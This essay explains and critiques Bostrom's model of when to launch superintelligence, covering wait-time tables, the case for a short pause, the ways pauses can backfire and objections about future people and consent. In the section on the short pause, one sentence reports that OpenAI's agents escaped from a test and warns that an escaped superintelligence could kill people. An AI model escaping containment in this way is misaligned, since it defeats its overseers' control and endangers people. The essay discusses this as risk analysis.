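The wait is much longer still if the goal is to avoid human extinction. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Damon Binder that compares the danger of launching superintelligence with the danger that something else destroys humanity first. In Binder's model, people should launch when another year of waiting would raise the chance of a safe launch by the same proportion as the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. This is the simplified rule with m as that extinction risk instead of the death rate.

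| Yearly loss from waiting, m | Wait if k = 0.02 | Wait if k = 0.1 | Wait if k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5%, Bostrom's death rate | None | 9 years | 3 years |
| 1%, closer to the real death rate | 20 years | 17 years | 4 years |
| 0.1%, extinction from other causes | 118 years | 39 years | 6 years |

The bottom row fits Bostrom's own 2003 argument that even very long delays can be right if they lower the risk of extinction. That argument takes an impersonal view, which also counts people who don't exist yet. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, a century's delay would take away a ten-millionth of the time that extinction would.

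Binder concluded that publishing a new safety method could make extinction more likely, because it could persuade a government to launch AI too early. Suppose a government fears a war and estimates its own risk of destruction at 1% a year. With k = 0.1, it would launch once the risk from AI was down to 9%, although humanity as a whole should wait until that risk was about 1%. A method that cut the risk from 15% to 8% would therefore persuade the government to launch when it would otherwise have waited.

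The best wait also differs from person to person. With a starting risk of 50% and k = 0.1, someone with at least a 10% chance of dying each year should want an immediate launch, while someone with a 0.5% chance should want to wait over 23 years. Bostrom adds that poor and unhappy people have less to lose, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch. He thinks caring about relatives makes little difference overall, because old people's concern for their grandchildren's safety offsets young people's wish for their grandparents to live.

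### Why Bostrom favours a short pause at the end

The rate of safety progress will probably change over time. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once superintelligence exists but is not yet in general use, because researchers can then test the system itself and use its abilities to speed up their work. He expects progress to slow again as they solve the easier problems.

The table shows one of his scenarios, in which the risk is 50% when the capability first exists. The last column is calculated from the simplified rule, using his death rate.

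| Period after the capability exists | Fall in risk | Risk at the end | Keep waiting while risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 70% a year | 35% | 2% |
| Next year | 25% a year | 26% | 8% |
| Next five years | 5% a year | 20% | 33% |
| After that | 2% a year | Keeps falling slowly | 55% |

After 1.3 years, the risk is 26%. Progress is then so slow that waiting longer is worthwhile only if the risk is above 33%, so people should launch. Bostrom's fuller calculation also gives a wait of 1.3 years. If the risk started at 80%, he would wait 6.3 years.

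This is the mathematical case for a surgical pause, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some scenarios he would speed up development to reach the productive period sooner. Suppose the capability is five years away, the risk is 50% now and research lowers it by 5% a year until then. If people could build superintelligence at once, the best plan in his model would be to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years.

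The burst of progress is an assumption, and nobody has measured how large it would be. The pause is short only if the death rate is high. At a death rate of 1% a year, the simplified rule extends it from 1.3 years to 6.3. The model also assumes that the system does no harm until people launch it, but a superintelligence that escaped from a test, as OpenAI's agents did, could kill people before anyone decided to launch it.

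Bostrom considers the possibility that the world might become more dangerous while people wait, for instance because weaker AI helps terrorists make biological weapons. If the death rate doubled during the pause, the best wait given a starting risk of 20% would fall from 1.3 years to under seven months.

He also models what happens when people don't know the starting risk but can run safety tests. Instead of setting a launch date in advance, they should then plan to launch early if the tests go well and wait if they don't. The tests help only if the people in charge act on the results. In one scenario, testing extends the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, it shortens the pause by two years because good results let people launch sooner.

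### How pauses can do harm

The calculations so far have assumed that people can choose a launch date. Bostrom lists 14 ways a real pause, or a campaign for one, could make things worse, including overhang, cheating and a ban that never ends. He also worries that a pause that comes too early will seem pointless, and that people will then refuse to pause again when it matters. If governments ignore calls for a pause and no catastrophe follows, people may stop listening to those who warned them.

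A pause with an exemption for national security could move AI research into the armed forces, where the public has less oversight and the work is more likely to be destructive. Badly written rules could keep safety staff busy with paperwork. A recession caused by a pause could make countries more hostile to one another. Campaigning for a pause could turn some supporters violent, or lead AI companies to unite against it and sideline their own safety researchers.

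Bostrom thinks a leading company would avoid most of these problems if it used its lead to pause. That pause would need no new authority to enforce it and would end when a rival caught up. A government moratorium could last too long, especially if it grew out of general hostility to AI. A strictly enforced worldwide ban has the highest risk of becoming permanent because nobody could continue the work elsewhere.

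As a reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out, much of this list describes pauses that fail, and a successful pause would also stop progress in chips and methods. But people have to decide whether to attempt a pause before they know whether it will succeed. In the earlier example with k = 0.1, a perfectly timed pause raises a person's chance of living to a safe launch from 50% to 64%. A 21% chance that the pause never ends would erase that gain. At a death rate of 1%, it would take a 35% chance to erase the gain.

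People following Bostrom's model would eventually launch, even if they repeated the calculation every year for whoever was then alive, as long as research kept lowering the risk. Each new calculation would start from a lower risk and give a shorter wait.

Real decision-makers might still put off the launch forever. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who keeps hesitating at the edge of cold water. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each group has reasons to leave the launch to the next. *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, a short commentary on Bostrom's paper, predicts the opposite in Western countries, where many politicians are old and would gain from an early launch.

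### Leaving out future people

A reader tested how much the results depend on ignoring future people. He assumed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to protect future generations, all of it by delaying the launch. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch falls from about 19% to 6%. If people would give up half their life expectancy, they would wait at least 28 years in every case he tested. His method is crude because it doesn't check whether the last years of delay are worth the lost life expectancy, but it shows that even modest concern for future people can lengthen the wait from months to about a decade.

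The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's calculation leaves out what people want. He thinks most people would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He would also require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

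Bostrom replied to similar objections from readers that the interests of living people could be one part of a more complete moral view, and that it is useful to study one part at a time. In his surgery comparison, the analysis only informs the patient's final decision. He also argued that governments do far more for their present citizens than for people who may live centuries from now.

A critic answered that governments can care less about future people without being indifferent to human extinction. He also said that if earlier generations had followed Bostrom's reasoning, they would have risked everything for tiny chances of immortality. This seems right, because Bostrom's calculation treats extinction as no worse than the deaths of everyone now alive. Bostrom says his results don't support any particular policy, but Haggstrom fears that politicians will take them literally.

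Some outcomes could also be worse than death. For example, a few people might use superintelligence to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If such a life were as bad as 1,400 healthy years are good, each percentage point of that risk would cancel out a percentage point of the chance of success. Another reader asked why everyone should expect to live longer. If only billionaires could afford life-extending treatment, average life expectancy would barely rise, and a large risk of extinction would no longer be worth taking.

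### Longer lives without superintelligence

The case for hurrying is weaker if medicine can extend lives without superintelligence. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that a new treatment will slow ageing by 90% within five years. They might sensibly wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most of them would live to see it. About as many people would die during those 50 years as would die in less than ten years at today's death rates.

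He also calculates what happens if the death rate drops to one in 1,400 as soon as people can build superintelligence. For the scenario in the last table, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3. If people also care more about the distant future, it grows to 14.9 years. They might still launch eventually, because superintelligence could make life better as well as longer.

One reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a medical breakthrough is, although Bostrom admits it would change his answer considerably. Bostrom's reply gave no probability, but he agreed that better longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer delays worthwhile and said progress had been slow. He hopes that AI short of superintelligence could speed it up, which he sees as another reason to pause late.

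Others suggested cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. If it works, deaths during a delay might not be permanent. Bostrom thinks there is a fair chance that existing methods preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone uses them.

Readers also called the 1,400-year lifespan arbitrary. Bostrom agreed and said the number was only an illustration. He added that in his fuller models, launching immediately would not be the best choice in every realistic case, even if people lived for a billion years.

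### Research that pays off only at the end

Bostrom's models assume that every year of research makes AI a little safer. This is reasonable for a field with many projects, but a long-term research agenda may not make AI any safer until it is complete.

Suppose the risk stays at 50% until researchers finish a theory and then drops to 5%. If the theory takes ten years, waiting for it raises a person's chance of living to a safe launch from 50% to 74%, even at Bostrom's death rate. Yet in most of those years, waiting one more year looks like a mistake, because people die and AI gets no safer. The table shows the longest wait for the theory that still beats launching immediately.

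| Chance that the theory works | Longest worthwhile wait, 2.5% death rate | Longest worthwhile wait, 1% death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 26 years | 64 years |
| 50% | 15 years | 37 years |

The 25-year steps in Soares's model are barely worth waiting for at the higher death rate, and only if they are certain to succeed. At the lower rate, they are worth waiting for even if they have only a 50% chance of success.

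As the work nears completion, the case for continuing becomes stronger, because fewer people will die before it is done. But if researchers always report that they need another ten years, people may keep deciding that ten years is worth it. Each missed deadline should make them less confident that the theory will ever work. At Bostrom's death rate, another ten years is no longer worthwhile once they put the chance of success below about 32%. At a death rate of 1%, the threshold is about 12%.
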